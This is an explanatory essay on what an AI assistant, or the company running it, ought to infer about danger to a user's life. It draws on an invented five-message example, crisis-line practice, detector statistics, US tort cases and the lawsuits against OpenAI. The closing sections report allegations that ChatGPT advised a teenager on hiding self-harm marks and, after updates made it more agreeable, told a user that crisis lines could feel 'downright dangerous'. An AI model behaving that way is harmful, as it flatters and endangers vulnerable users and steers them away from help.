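# What an AI assistant should be expected to infer about danger to a user's life

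## What it means to say an assistant ought to have known

An AI assistant is a program, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that uses a language model to answer messages in ordinary prose. People use the same assistant for recipes, cover letters and personal matters. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) cites a survey of 2,028 people in the UK, in which 33% said they had used an AI assistant for emotional support, companionship or social conversation. Some users' messages show that their lives are in danger. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has estimated that about 0.15% of its users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Several families have sued AI companies, alleging that an assistant contributed to a death.

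After a user dies, people who read the messages often say that the assistant, or the company running it, ought to have known. Sometimes the user had stated the danger outright. More often the signs were indirect or weeks apart, which makes the claim harder to judge.

Besides suicide, danger to life includes overdose, whether the person meant it or misjudged a dose. It also includes untreated illness, as when someone mentions chest pain while asking for help with a report, and violence by another person, as when a partner's threats come up in a request to reword a text message. The danger can be urgent whatever the person intended. *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2024), the guide for counselors at the US crisis line 988 Lifeline, counts any action that could cause lethal self-harm as an attempt in progress, even if the person did not mean to die.

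### An invented example

An invented user opens five separate conversations with an assistant over three weeks. On day 1 the user has lost a job and wants help with a CV. On day 6 the user asks for a weekly schedule and mentions hardly sleeping. On day 13 the user asks for a notice to find the dog a new home. On day 19 the user asks whether life insurance pays out after a suicide. On day 21 the user thanks the assistant for everything and says goodbye.

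Each message has an innocent reading. Plenty of people lose jobs, and this user is looking for another. Worry about money keeps people awake. The user may have to give up the dog to move to a cheaper flat that does not allow pets. Mayo Clinic's *Stay alert for warning signs of suicide* treats giving away belongings as a sign when there is no reason for it, and here the lost income provides one. The insurance question could come from a novelist, someone whose cousin has just died, or someone reading the exclusions in a new policy. People also thank chatbots and say goodbye to them, especially before cancelling a subscription.

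Three of the five messages match signs listed in the US National Institute of Mental Health's *Warning Signs of Suicide*: sleeping more or less than usual, giving away important items (if a dog counts as one) and saying goodbye. The institute urges people to get help soon, particularly if the behavior is new or has increased.

Counting the messages that fit a suicidal reading proves little, because they can fit an innocent one too. Money trouble could explain the messages about the job, the sleep, the dog and even the sudden interest in insurance, but it doesn't explain well why the user asked about suicide in particular. If the user is thinking of dying, that question is easy to explain, and so is the goodbye two days later. Someone reading the messages separately can find a different innocent explanation for each, but someone who has all five needs one explanation for all of them, and the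 innocent one now has trouble with the question about suicide. It may still be more likely, since far more people lose jobs than die by suicide.

All five messages are implicit cues, meaning they suggest danger only in combination with context, whereas an explicit cue would state the danger. Even in the insurance question, the user mentions suicide without saying they are considering it. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes this kind of case, in which a request that looks ordinary alone can mean something very different after signs of distress.

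### Four questions inside one

Asking whether the assistant ought to have known that this user's life was in danger means asking what the user's words show, what a reader may infer from them, how sure the reader must be before acting, and what the reader should then do.

The user mentions a lost job, bad sleep and a dog that needs a home, asks about insurance, and says goodbye. A wish to die is an inference from these details. Two people can agree that it is possible but disagree about whether the inference is strong enough to act on. They may agree about the evidence but have different actions in mind, with one imagining a gentle question and the other a police visit. How sure an assistant needs to be depends on the action being considered.

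The 988 Lifeline crisis line sets a much lower threshold for asking about suicide than for sending emergency services without the person's consent. It requires counselors to ask everyone who makes contact whether they have had thoughts of suicide in the past few days and whether they have done anything to harm themselves that day, with no evidence needed beyond the contact itself. In a text chat, the guide recommends asking within roughly the first five to seven messages. Sending emergency services without consent is a last resort, for cases where staff believe a life-threatening injury is otherwise likely or an attempt is already in progress.

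An assistant cannot adopt the first rule unchanged. The guide asks everybody because they have contacted a suicide prevention service, and somebody who wants a notice about a dog has not. A general-purpose assistant therefore needs some reason even to ask the question. It can also take milder steps than asking. Peart and colleagues grade replies on a five-level scale: no acknowledgement of the distress, empathy alone, a suggestion that the user might seek support, a firm instruction to seek it, and a reply that puts the user's safety before the task.

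Splitting up the question also helps locate a failure. The system may never have had the earlier messages. It may have had them but replied without taking them into account. Its designers may have set the threshold for acting too high. Or it may have detected the danger and responded uselessly, for instance by adding a helpline number to a cheerful answer about insurance.

### Knowing, and having reason to know

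Lawyers distinguish actual knowledge from constructive knowledge. Actual knowledge is awareness of a fact, for example because the user stated it or an employee read the conversation. Constructive knowledge is what the law treats someone as knowing because they should have concluded it, whether or not they did. In everyday language, it is what they "ought to have known."

A pensions case shows the difference between knowing something and being expected to have known it. In *Intel Corporation Investment Policy Committee v. Sulyma* (2020), a former Intel employee sued over how the company's retirement plans had invested his money. Intel argued that he had missed a three-year deadline, which ran from the day he had "actual knowledge", because it had sent him disclosures long before. Its records showed that he had repeatedly visited the website that held many of them, but he testified that he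 did not remember reviewing the relevant ones. The trial court sided with Intel, reasoning that he should not benefit from failing to look further. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, holding that a person has actual knowledge only once he is in fact aware of the information. The official summary of the ruling contrasts this with constructive knowledge, which the law sometimes imputes to a person who fails to learn what "a reasonably diligent person" would have learned.

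A message on a company's server that no one at the company has read resembles the disclosures the employee never opened. The company has received it but does not, in this strict sense, know what it contains. Most of the argument about chatbots therefore concerns constructive knowledge. The ruling still allows a party to prove actual knowledge through circumstantial evidence, or to argue that the other side was willfully blind, an argument that a company could face if it deliberately avoided looking. However, the ruling interprets one pension statute and does not settle any question about a duty to protect someone's life.

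Maine Legislature's *MRS Title 31, §1002. Knowledge and notice*, a statute on business partnerships, determines what a person had reason to know from "all of the facts known to the person at the time". "All of the facts" favors reading the five messages together, but "at the time" bars a judge from using a death on day 22 to interpret the message of day 13.

Statutes and rulings of this kind apply to people and companies. When said of a language model, "ought to have known" is shorthand for the claim that a carefully designed assistant, given the same messages, would have taken the danger into account in its reply. This claim doesn't depend on whether the model has beliefs, but it does require a standard for what a competent reader would have understood from those messages.

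Peart and colleagues worked with three community mental health support workers to write nine scenarios in which a user asks for everyday help and lets slip five cues of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. The researchers meant the cues to cause concern together, though none would amount to a crisis alone. One version of each scenario puts all five cues in the last of 21 messages, and the other spreads them out, one every fifth message. Two of the support workers said what reply they would expect in each case. Spreading out the cues lowered one worker's expectation in one scenario and otherwise made no difference.

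Whether the cues appeared together or separately made a large difference to most of the six models in the study. GPT-5.5 met the workers' standard in 59% of conversations when the cues appeared together and in 3% when they appeared separately. For Claude Opus 5, the figures were 97% and 87%. At least one model available in 2026 could therefore usually do what the support workers asked, which makes it difficult to argue that nobody could expect this of an assistant. However, the benchmark relies somewhat on hindsight. The workers helped devise the cues and knew there was something to find, whereas an assistant receives such remarks among many that indicate no danger. The researchers also ran the models without the memory and safety classifiers that companies add to their products, so the percentages describe the models and not the finished services.

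### Three knowers

The word "assistant" hides at least three places where the information might come together, and the invented user looks different from each.

A model working within one conversation can see only that conversation. On day 21 it sees a thank-you and a goodbye, and no sensible standard could require it to raise an alarm on that basis. If the user had kept everything in one long thread, the model would have had all five messages, and the same reply on day 21 would be much harder to defend.

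A model with memory has some record of earlier conversations, and what it can be expected to know depends on what that record keeps. In May 2026 OpenAI described "safety summaries", short factual notes that a specially trained model writes about earlier context relevant to safety. The system keeps them for a limited time and uses them only where a serious concern arises. In OpenAI's own tests of difficult cases spread over several conversations, safe responses about suicide and self-harm improved by 39%. OpenAI gives no starting rate with that figure, so readers can't tell from it how often the model still fails.

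A deeper problem with selective memory is that a person or model must flag a message as relevant to safety before anything explains why it is. The insurance question would plausibly prompt a note, but the mention of the dog on day 13 probably would not, and without that note there is less evidence of the later pattern. Keeping everything would solve that problem but would obviously reduce privacy. OpenAI also limits the work to self-harm and harm to others, which leaves out users who are ill or whose partners are violent.

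The company is the third party that may know about the danger. It may run a classifier, a separate model that scores messages or conversations for a category such as self-harm. It may also have a trained person review flagged conversations and decide what to do. These safeguards can differ by type of danger. THE Journal's *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features* (2025) includes a list of OpenAI's measures from September 2025, with human review listed for potential harm to others, and training in empathetic replies and referral to helplines listed for self-harm.

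Once a reviewer has read the five messages, a person knows what they say, and the argument shifts from what the company should have learned to what it should have inferred and done. The case is harder when a classifier gives the conversation a high score that no person ever sees. Nobody is aware of the danger, but the company's own instrument has flagged the conversation, which seems a stronger ground for constructive knowledge than an unread message alone. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* also acknowledges that a single message may seem harmless while a pattern within or across conversations suggests something more concerning. A company that has written this will struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen such patterns.

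### Ideation, plan, intent and imminent risk

Suicidal ideation means thoughts of ending one's life. The *Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale (C-SSRS)* (Posner, Brent and colleagues, 2008), a clinical interview, sorts these thoughts into five levels of severity. The mildest is a wish to be dead or not to wake up. Next come general thoughts of killing oneself, then thoughts that include a method but no intent to act, then thoughts with some intent but no specific plan. The most severe is a specific plan together with intent. On this scale, a person who has thought of a method has a plan only once they have started to work out the details.

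Intent is the hardest of these to read from a transcript. The *Self-Directed Violence Classification System*, developed with the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, defines it as implicit or explicit evidence that a person wishes to die, means to kill themselves and understands the probable consequences. A clinician may also record intent as undetermined. Both instruments count giving things away in preparation for death as a preparatory act. Finding the dog a home could therefore be a step towards suicide or a household chore, and because the user's intent isn't clear from the message, "undetermined" would be the accurate entry.

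Imminent risk is a judgement that a person may act within hours or days unless someone intervenes. The 988 Lifeline asks its staff to look for a close connection in time between the person's present state and actions that could lead to suicide. It says they may find imminent risk where someone states both a desire and an intent to die and has the capability to carry it out. A person can have suicidal thoughts for years without being at imminent risk.

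The Columbia scale and the crisis line's assessment both depend on asking questions. An assistant that only reads, without asking, has only what the user volunteers. Nobody has asked about desire, intent or capability in the five invented messages, so they could not establish imminent risk on the crisis line's terms, though they could well give the assistant a reason to ask.

### Why a good detector is usually wrong

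Four statistical terms describe how well any detector of danger works. Sensitivity is the share of real cases it catches. Specificity is the share of non-cases it clears. The base rate is how common the danger is in the whole group. Positive predictive value, which a reviewer most wants to know, is the share of flagged people who are real cases.

Suppose that a company runs a classifier on the conversations of 100,000 users, of whom 100 are in danger. The numbers are made up.

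| | In danger | Not in danger | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 999 | 1,089 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 98,901 | 98,911 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

The classifier catches 90 of the 100 real cases, a sensitivity of 90%. It clears 98,901 of the 99,900 others, a specificity of 99%. Yet only 90 of the 1,089 people it flags are in danger, so its positive predictive value is about 8%, and eleven flags in twelve are false alarms. The general formula is:

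positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

The positive predictive value is low because the base rate of danger in this group is 0.1%. In a group where 10% are in danger, the same classifier would have a positive predictive value of about 91%.

Context affects the inference in the same way. Very few of the users who say goodbye to an assistant are in danger. The share is presumably higher among those who say it two days after asking about suicide and life insurance and eight days after giving up a dog, though any figure would be a guess. The earlier messages place the user in a smaller group with a different base rate, so the same goodbye is more reason for concern.

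Sensitivity also depends on whether one counts whole conversations or single turns. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) tested a safety system on conversations that clinical annotators had marked for risk. It reports high sensitivity per conversation and lower sensitivity per turn, largely because the system and the annotators placed the start of the risk at different points. Where two or more annotators agreed that there was risk, they put its onset at the same turn in 61.3% of conversations. Two careful readers of the invented messages might likewise agree that the user could be in danger but choose different days, one the day of the notice about the dog and the other the day of the insurance question. A court or a grieving family would want to know what the company should have been doing in the six days between them.

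## How the law decides when a person should have known of a danger

A family suing over those six days would most likely plead negligence, the branch of American law that makes people pay for harm they cause by carelessness. The family would have to prove that the defendant had a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid harm to another person, and breached it by doing less than a reasonably careful person would have done. They would also have to prove that the breach caused the harm and that the harm is of a kind the law compensates, though the second point is rarely in dispute after a death. Causation is often the hard part of a suicide case, because the family has to show that a better response would probably have kept the person alive.

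Courts may consider at two points whether someone should have known of a danger. A judge deciding whether a duty exists considers, among other things, how foreseeable the harm was. If there is a duty, a jury may then have to decide whether this defendant should have recognized the danger and done more. In *Bellah v. Greenson* (1978), a suit against a psychiatrist, the California Court of Appeal treated the existence of a duty as mainly a question of law, and the choice of precautions as a question of fact for a trial with expert witnesses. A defendant who owes no duty can therefore win before anyone examines what the warning signs meant.

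Courts are still working out whether any of these rules bind AI companies. They made the rules for jailers, therapists, pastors and university staff, and they expect very different things of each group.

### Why bystanders usually owe nothing

A friend who received all five of the invented user's messages and did nothing would probably not owe the user's family damages. In *Nguyen v. Massachusetts Institute of Technology*, a case about a student's death, the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court (2018) restated the general rule that nobody has a duty to prevent another person's suicide. People generally have no duty to rescue someone from other dangers either, even when that person may die without help.

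The rule that people generally have no duty to protect others comes from an old distinction between causing harm and failing to prevent it. In a footnote to *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976), the best-known American case on the duty to protect, the California Supreme Court called the rule morally questionable. The court said the rule survives because it is hard to write a workable one for situations where fifty people might all fail to help the same victim. Courts have therefore kept the rule and added exceptions.

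The exceptions are special relationships, which create a duty to protect someone where none would otherwise exist. The clearest case is custody. A jailer has to look out for danger to prisoners because they can't leave their cells to find a doctor, and a hospital has a similar duty to its inpatients. Doctors and therapists also have a special relationship with patients who live at home. The *Restatement of Torts*, a summary of American case law that judges often follow although it doesn't bind them, limits the duty to risks that arise within the relationship. For example, a college may be responsible for an unsafe lacrosse practice but not for everything that happens to its students.

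The bystander rule protects only people who did not create the danger. Someone whose own conduct puts another person at risk owes the ordinary duty to take care, and the injured person doesn't need to show a special relationship.

### Reason to know and should know

Section 12 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts distinguishes two forms of constructive knowledge, "reason to know" and "should know". A person has "reason to know" a fact if they already have information that would lead someone of ordinary intelligence to infer it, or at least to act as though it were true. A person "should know" a fact if a reasonably careful person would have discovered it while carrying out a duty to someone else. Only "should know" can require a person to seek more information.

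Suppose a hospital requires its nurses to read every patient's chart, and one chart records a recent suicide attempt. A nurse who has read it has reason to know that the patient may be in danger. A nurse who skipped it lacks that information but should know, because reading the chart was part of the job. Someone who has all five invented messages is in the same position as the nurse who read the chart, and the argument is about what the messages imply. A therapist who heard only the remark about sleep could still face criticism for not asking why. Maine's partnership statute is a reason-to-know rule because it is based on the facts a person knew at the time.

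Judges do not always distinguish "should know" from "reason to know." In discussing prisoner suicide, the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court quoted a Restatement comment that a jailer is not liable if he neither knows nor should know of the risk. It then quoted an earlier case reporting that most courts elsewhere had required evidence that the jailer knew, or had reason to know, of the prisoner's suicidal tendency. The two standards could give different results for a guard who never opened the prisoner's file.

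Under the Restatement, people are also expected to use any knowledge and skill they have beyond the ordinary. A crisis counselor who takes charge of an injured stranger has to notice what a reasonable person with that training would notice. This rule raises the standard of care for someone who already owes a duty, but it doesn't create the duty. A counselor who overhears a worrying conversation on a train has no more duty to step in than any other bystander.

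Professionals must also meet a minimum standard of skill. A therapist must show the skill that members of the profession ordinarily have, and can't excuse herself by saying she lacks it. If she knows more than her colleagues, she may have to use that knowledge too.

### What the therapists in Tarasoff knew

The California Supreme Court decided *Tarasoff* before any trial, so the facts in the opinion are largely what the victim's parents alleged. In August 1969 Prosenjit Poddar was an outpatient at a hospital at the University of California, Berkeley. He told his psychologist, Lawrence Moore, that he was going to kill a girl when she came home from a summer in Brazil. He didn't name her, but she was readily identifiable as Tatiana Tarasoff.

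Moore and two psychiatrists decided that Poddar should be committed to a mental hospital for observation, and Moore asked the campus police to help. Officers detained Poddar, thought he was rational, and let him go after he promised to stay away from Tarasoff. The head of the psychiatry department then asked the police to return Moore's letter, had the copies and Moore's therapy notes destroyed, and ordered that nobody try to confine Poddar. No one warned Tarasoff or her parents. Poddar persuaded her brother to share an apartment with him near her home. On October 27, after she returned, Poddar killed her.

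The trial court dismissed the parents' claims. On appeal, the Supreme Court held that they could sue the therapists and the university for failing to protect Tarasoff, though a state statute made the therapists immune for failing to confine Poddar. The campus police had no special relationship with either Poddar or Tarasoff, so they owed her no duty to warn. The therapists had a special relationship with Poddar, and the court held that this was enough to create a duty to the person he threatened.

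Under the court's rule, a therapist who "determines", or "pursuant to the standards of his profession should determine", that a patient presents a serious danger of violence to another person must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim. That may mean warning the victim, calling the police or doing something else the circumstances call for. "Determines" requires actual knowledge, or at least an actual conclusion. "Should determine" requires only constructive knowledge, measured by what a competent colleague would have concluded.

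The parents needed to rely only on the word "determines", because they alleged that the therapists had in fact predicted the killing. Justice Stanley Mosk agreed with the result for that reason, but he objected to judging therapists by the predictions they should have made. He wrote that psychiatric predictions of violence were so unreliable that this standard would lead into "the wonderland of clairvoyance". He would have imposed a duty to warn only on a therapist who actually predicts violence.

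Justice William Clark, who dissented, cited a study of 989 people whom psychiatrists had judged too dangerous for ordinary mental hospitals. After a U.S. Supreme Court decision led to their transfer to such hospitals, only seven did or threatened anything serious enough to be sent back within a year. This is slightly weaker evidence against the psychiatrists' predictions than it seems, because more than half stayed on as voluntary patients and staff may have prevented some violence. Clark also feared that a duty to warn would drive patients away from therapy or make them less candid, and so increase violence overall.

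The majority answered that therapists need only show the ordinary skill of their profession, and that hindsight alone can't prove negligence. It added that a warning burdens the patient much less than confinement does, so a therapist may have to warn on evidence too weak to justify confinement. It considered the risk of unnecessary warnings reasonable because other warnings might save lives.

This answer works well for a therapist who has already concluded that a patient is dangerous, but less well for one who has not. As Clark pointed out, a standard of ordinary professional skill assumes that the profession is able to identify dangerous patients. If competent therapists disagree about which patients are dangerous, a jury has little besides the outcome by which to judge the defendant.

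The majority sensibly limited how far a therapist must go to identify a victim. It accepted that requiring the therapist to question the patient or investigate independently would sometimes be unreasonable. But when a moment's thought would reveal who the victim is, the therapist can't use the patient's failure to give a name as an excuse.

### California's retreat to a stated threat

In 1985 the California legislature narrowed the rule. Under section 43.92 of the Civil Code, reproduced in the California Board of Psychology's *SB 1134 (Yee)* (2012), a psychotherapist can be liable for failing to predict a patient's violence or protect others from it only if the patient has communicated a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim. A therapist who makes reasonable efforts to tell both the victim and the police has met the duty. In 2012 the legislature renamed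 the duty to "warn and protect" as a duty to "protect", and stated that it intended no other change.

Besides removing "should determine", the statute also gives immunity to a therapist who concludes from a patient's manner and history that the patient is about to hurt someone, if the patient has made no threat. The legislature thus went further than Mosk, who would have kept a duty for any therapist who actually predicted violence. Poddar's therapists would still have had a duty under the statute, because he had told Moore what he meant to do and the victim was easy to identify.

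The therapist must still judge whether a threat is serious and whether the victim is identifiable. The threat doesn't have to come directly from the patient. In *Ewing v. Goldstein* (2004), a therapist had learned of a threat from the patient's father, and the California Court of Appeal held that the trial judge had read the statute too narrowly by requiring the patient himself to communicate it. *Your Duty to Report Serious Threats of Violence*, from the therapists' association CAMFT, explains that once a threat is communicated, the therapist must also report the patient's identity to local police within 24 hours.

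Lior (2026), in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, counts 29 states where therapists have a mandatory duty to warn or protect and 17 where the duty is permissive, meaning that they may disclose a threat but need not. The remaining four recognize no such duty. States also differ considerably in what triggers the duty. Lior notes that some courts ask whether the harm was foreseeable, while others require a closer connection between the danger and a particular victim.

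Washington State has one of the broader rules. In *Volk v. DeMeerleer* (2016), a psychiatrist had treated an outpatient for about nine years. The patient had sometimes spoken of suicidal and homicidal thoughts but had never named his former girlfriend or her children as targets. He killed her and one of her sons, then himself. The Washington Supreme Court held that mental health professionals must act with the reasonable care their profession's standards require to protect a patient's foreseeable victims, and that a jury should decide whether these victims were foreseeable.

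California's statute would probably have protected the psychiatrist, because the patient had not threatened an identifiable person. In Washington, a jury could consider what the psychiatrist should have concluded from years of sessions. Washington's approach gives some protection to victims whom a patient never mentions, but it leaves therapists less certain about when they must act.

### When the patient is the one in danger

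The hypothetical user threatened nobody else. In California, a therapist still has a duty to treat a patient carefully when the patient's own life is in danger, but the state has not extended the duty to warn to such cases.

Tammy Bellah died of an overdose in 1973 while a Berkeley psychiatrist, Daniel Greenson, was treating her as an outpatient. He had concluded in December 1972 that she was disposed to suicide and recorded this in his notes. Her parents, who were living in New Jersey when she died, sued him for failing to prevent her death and for failing to tell them how serious her condition was.

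The California Court of Appeal held that a psychiatrist who knows a patient is likely to attempt suicide must take the preventive steps that good medical practice calls for. But it refused to require the psychiatrist in the case to tell the patient's parents. It read *Tarasoff* to mean that only a danger of violence to others was serious enough to override confidentiality, and it reasoned that patients who expected disclosure might avoid treatment or hide their thoughts. State law did allow psychiatrists to disclose a risk of suicide when necessary to prevent it, so he could have told the parents.

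The parents lost because they had sued too late, so the court didn't need to decide whether the psychiatrist had a duty. The California Supreme Court later stressed that the court's remarks about that duty had not settled the issue. In *Kockelman v. Segal* (1998), a lower court had ruled that, merely because a man was an outpatient, his psychiatrist owed him no duty. The man had died by suicide. The Court of Appeal reversed that ruling, so treating a patient outside a hospital doesn't relieve a psychiatrist of the duty.

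Greenson's own notes show that he had actual knowledge of the danger. A therapist who missed the signs would face an ordinary malpractice claim, in which the family must show that the treatment fell below the profession's standard. Constructive knowledge comes into such a claim through questions such as whether a competent therapist would have asked about suicide, and what she would have learned from the answer.

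### Counselors without clinical training

Kenneth Nally, who was 24, belonged to a large Protestant church in Los Angeles County whose pastors counseled members. In March 1979 he survived an overdose. In the hospital he told two pastors separately that he was sorry he had not succeeded. They didn't pass this on, apparently because they assumed the staff knew about his condition. A hospital psychiatrist recommended that he enter a psychiatric hospital, but Nally and his father were reluctant. His parents later refused the psychiatrist's offer to have him committed involuntarily.

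Eleven days before his death, Nally asked a pastor whether Christians who die by suicide are still saved. The question was an implicit cue, much like the invented user's question about insurance, but the pastor knew far more about the person asking. The pastor replied that a person once saved is always saved, but that it would be wrong to think in such terms. He arranged a physical examination and did not refer Nally to a psychiatrist.

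The parents argued that the pastors should have referred their son to a mental health professional, but in *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the California Supreme Court held that the pastors had no duty to do so. The court had left open in *Tarasoff* whether foreseeability alone could create a duty to protect. In *Nally*, it held that neither foreseeability nor knowledge of the danger was enough. It distinguished the pastors, who had no control over Nally's surroundings, from a hospital with a patient on its ward. The judges also worried that liability would discourage people from offering free or religious counseling, and that people in trouble might avoid counseling for fear that what they said would get them committed.

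Causation was also a problem, because it was hard to see what another referral would have changed. Five physicians and a psychiatrist had examined Nally in the weeks after the overdose, and the pastors had arranged or encouraged many of those visits.

Justice Marcus Kaufman agreed that the pastors should win, but he thought they had owed Nally a minimal duty to recognize the limits of their competence and advise him to see a doctor. He thought they had fulfilled it. He didn't think they should have known Nally would kill himself, only that they had to see that suicide was enough of a possibility to make the advice necessary. A counselor needs much less evidence to see that than to predict a death.

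Kaufman's account of the record also conflicts with the majority's description of the pastors as people who offered only spiritual guidance. The church's own guide for counselors listed suicide and schizophrenia among the problems they could handle, and several pastors testified that they considered themselves competent to treat mental illness. The rules for this kind of appeal required the majority to read the evidence in the parents' favor. A footnote leaves open a different result when counselors without a therapist's license hold themselves out as professionals.

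### What a university must actually know

Han Duy Nguyen, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, died by suicide on campus in June 2009. His professors had known for more than a year that something was wrong. In a 2008 form, he described severe insomnia and a hospital stay, but not his depression or earlier suicide attempts. One professor spread out Nguyen's exams to reduce the pressure, and at a meeting in January 2009 warned colleagues that they might have "blood on their hands" if they failed Nguyen.

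On the day Nguyen died, a colleague wrote to the professor that he knew the professor had been worried about suicide. The colleague later testified that the professor had never used the word and had spoken only of serious consequences. The professor thought the chance that Nguyen, if he failed, would hurt himself or others was very small.

Evidence of this kind might well persuade a jury that the professors should have known, but the Massachusetts court required more. Under its holding, as reproduced by George Mason University, a university must take reasonable measures if it has actual knowledge that a student attempted suicide while enrolled or shortly before enrolling, or has stated plans or intentions to die by suicide. Suicidal ideation without a stated plan or intention does not trigger the duty, as Goodwin (2018), the law firm that represented MIT, emphasizes. Staff who are not clinicians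 don't have to probe for intentions that are not expressly evident.

Once the duty arises, the university must start its suicide prevention protocol. If it has none, staff must contact the officials who can help the student get clinical care, and if the student refuses care, they must notify the student's emergency contact. In an emergency, the reasonable step is to call police, fire or medical services. MIT owed Nguyen no such duty. He had never communicated a suicide plan or intention to any employee, and his earlier attempts happened well before he enrolled, according to passages quoted in Claims Journal's *Massachusetts Court Rules MIT Isn’t Liable for Student’s Suicide* (2018).

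The court gave weight to students' privacy and independence as adults, and its rule spares teachers from having to interpret every troubled email. But a student who hides a plan well may get less protection than one who states it, and a professor's sincere fear matters little under the rule without a statement or a known attempt. The court decided what the law may demand of professors, not whether they can recognize danger, and a sensible university would want its staff to ask even when the law doesn't require it.

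A later suit against Harvard involved a danger that the institution knew something about. The student, surnamed Tang, began his second year under a contract that required him to continue mental health care. He acknowledged this obligation to his adviser and denied any suicidal ideation, and a few days later he died by suicide. The trial court found that Harvard had met its limited duty under *Nguyen* (Holland & Knight, 2023), but The Harvard Crimson reported that claims against Tang's case manager could go ahead. An institution can thus satisfy the law by taking the required steps even if they fail to prevent a death, while an employee more closely involved in the student's care may still be liable.

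### Who must know what

A Massachusetts professor who received the five invented messages would have had no duty under this rule, because the user mentioned no suicide plan, intention or attempt. A California pastor would have had no duty either. A psychiatrist treating the user would be at much greater legal risk, because an expert witness could testify that a competent psychiatrist would have asked about suicide by day 19 at the latest. A hospital with the user on its ward would have to act if the facts known to its staff reasonably pointed to a danger of self-harm. The implicit cues are the same in each case, but only the psychiatrist and the hospital have a legal duty to interpret them.

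| Person | What they must know | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| Friend or stranger who did not create the danger | Knowledge alone creates no duty | Usually nothing |
| Jailer | In most states that have ruled on it, knows or has reason to know of a prisoner's suicidal tendency | Take reasonable care to protect the prisoner |
| Hospital with an inpatient, California | Knows facts from which it could reasonably conclude that the patient is likely to harm himself or others | Take reasonable care to prevent the harm |
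| Psychiatrist whose outpatient is suicidal, California | Knows that an attempt is likely, or would know with ordinary professional skill | Take the preventive steps that good practice requires; no duty to tell the family |
| Therapist whose patient may harm others, California under the 1976 rule | Determines, or by professional standards should determine, that the patient is seriously dangerous | Take reasonable care to protect the intended victim |
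| Therapist whose patient may harm others, California today | Has received a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim | Take reasonable steps to protect the victim; reasonable efforts to tell the victim and police are enough. Report the patient to police within 24 hours |
| Therapist whose patient may harm others, Washington State | Should foresee the danger by professional standards, even if the patient names no one | Take reasonable care to protect foreseeable victims |
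| Pastor or other counselor who is not a therapist, California | Knowledge or foreseeability of suicide creates no duty | No duty to refer; open question for those who claim to be professionals |
| University, Massachusetts | Actually knows of a stated plan or intention, or of an attempt during or shortly before enrollment | Start its protocol or contact officials who can arrange care; tell the emergency contact if the student refuses care; call emergency services if necessary |

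## What courts and legislatures ask of chatbot companies

A chatbot company does not fit neatly into any row of that table. Like the friend who receives the five messages, it has no license to treat the user and no custody of them. But it built the program that answered, and the bystander rule does not protect someone whose own conduct helped create the danger. Families who sue AI companies rely heavily on the company's role in building the program, arguing mostly that it sold a dangerous product and less often that it failed to rescue someone.

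### Why families sue over the product

The usual claims appear in Tech Justice Law's *Complaint* against OpenAI on behalf of Kristie Carrier, whose daughter Alice died by suicide in July 2025. Two of them rest on strict liability, under which a manufacturer may have to pay for harm from a defective product even if it was careful. California has two tests for a defective design, and neither depends on what the company knew about Alice. A design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the design's risks outweigh its benefits.

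Carrier claims that OpenAI failed to warn its users. A manufacturer must warn of dangers that it knew about, or could have known about from the science of the time. Carrier therefore has to show that OpenAI knew or could have known that GPT-4o, the model her daughter used, was dangerous to people with mental health problems. For this claim she doesn't have to show that anyone at the company should have known about her daughter.

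The complaint also alleges that OpenAI was negligent, meaning less careful than a reasonable technology company would have been. Some families add negligence per se, which treats breaking a statute as carelessness. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* lists four suits that use this theory, all citing California's law against deliberately aiding or encouraging a suicide. Because that law requires deliberate conduct, the theory is harder to prove, and showing that OpenAI should have known of the danger would hardly be enough.

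Section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, which Carrier's lawyers quote, bars a company that developed or used an AI system from arguing in its defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. The company can still argue that something else caused the death.

Even in a product liability case, the user's own messages are important evidence. The more clearly a user stated the danger, the harder it is to defend a design that let the chatbot continue as before. The information that companies allegedly had about the danger varies greatly from one suit to another.

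### When the user stated the danger

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. According to Fortune (2025), they allege that he told ChatGPT about his suicidal thoughts in December 2024. After an attempt in March, they say, he uploaded an image and asked how to hide the marks, and ChatGPT advised him. They also allege that ChatGPT sometimes gave him crisis resources but often did not.

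The Raines also cite OpenAI's own monitoring. Adam mentioned suicide 213 times, and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times. Tech Policy Press reports that the company's system allegedly flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, 181 of them with a confidence above 50%. These scores rate whether a message contains self-harm content, which is much easier to judge than whether the writer will attempt suicide. But Adam had described several attempts, so the danger was clear even without a classifier.

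The Raines' legal claims resemble Carrier's. According to the Los Angeles Times (2025), they also want OpenAI to verify users' ages, give parents control over minors' accounts, and automatically end conversations about suicide methods.

OpenAI answered in November 2025 that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that his full chat history shows it did not cause his death, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports. It added that Adam had told ChatGPT about recurring suicidal thoughts in the years before he used it. These arguments are about causation, but they would make it awkward for OpenAI to argue that the danger was hard to see. The repeated referrals show that ChatGPT had detected a problem, and Adam's history of suicidal thoughts was a further explicit cue.

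Alice Carrier, a 24-year-old web developer in Montreal, allegedly expressed suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT about 41 times between January 2024 and July 2025. Her mother concedes that the early replies were appropriate. When Alice asked in March 2024 how to deal with suicidal thoughts, ChatGPT suggested a helpline, therapy, a safety plan and talking to someone she trusted. The complaint blames later updates for making the model more agreeable. In the summer of 2025, when Alice objected that crisis lines were useless, ChatGPT replied that they could feel "downright dangerous" for people like her, and that it would not press the point that night.

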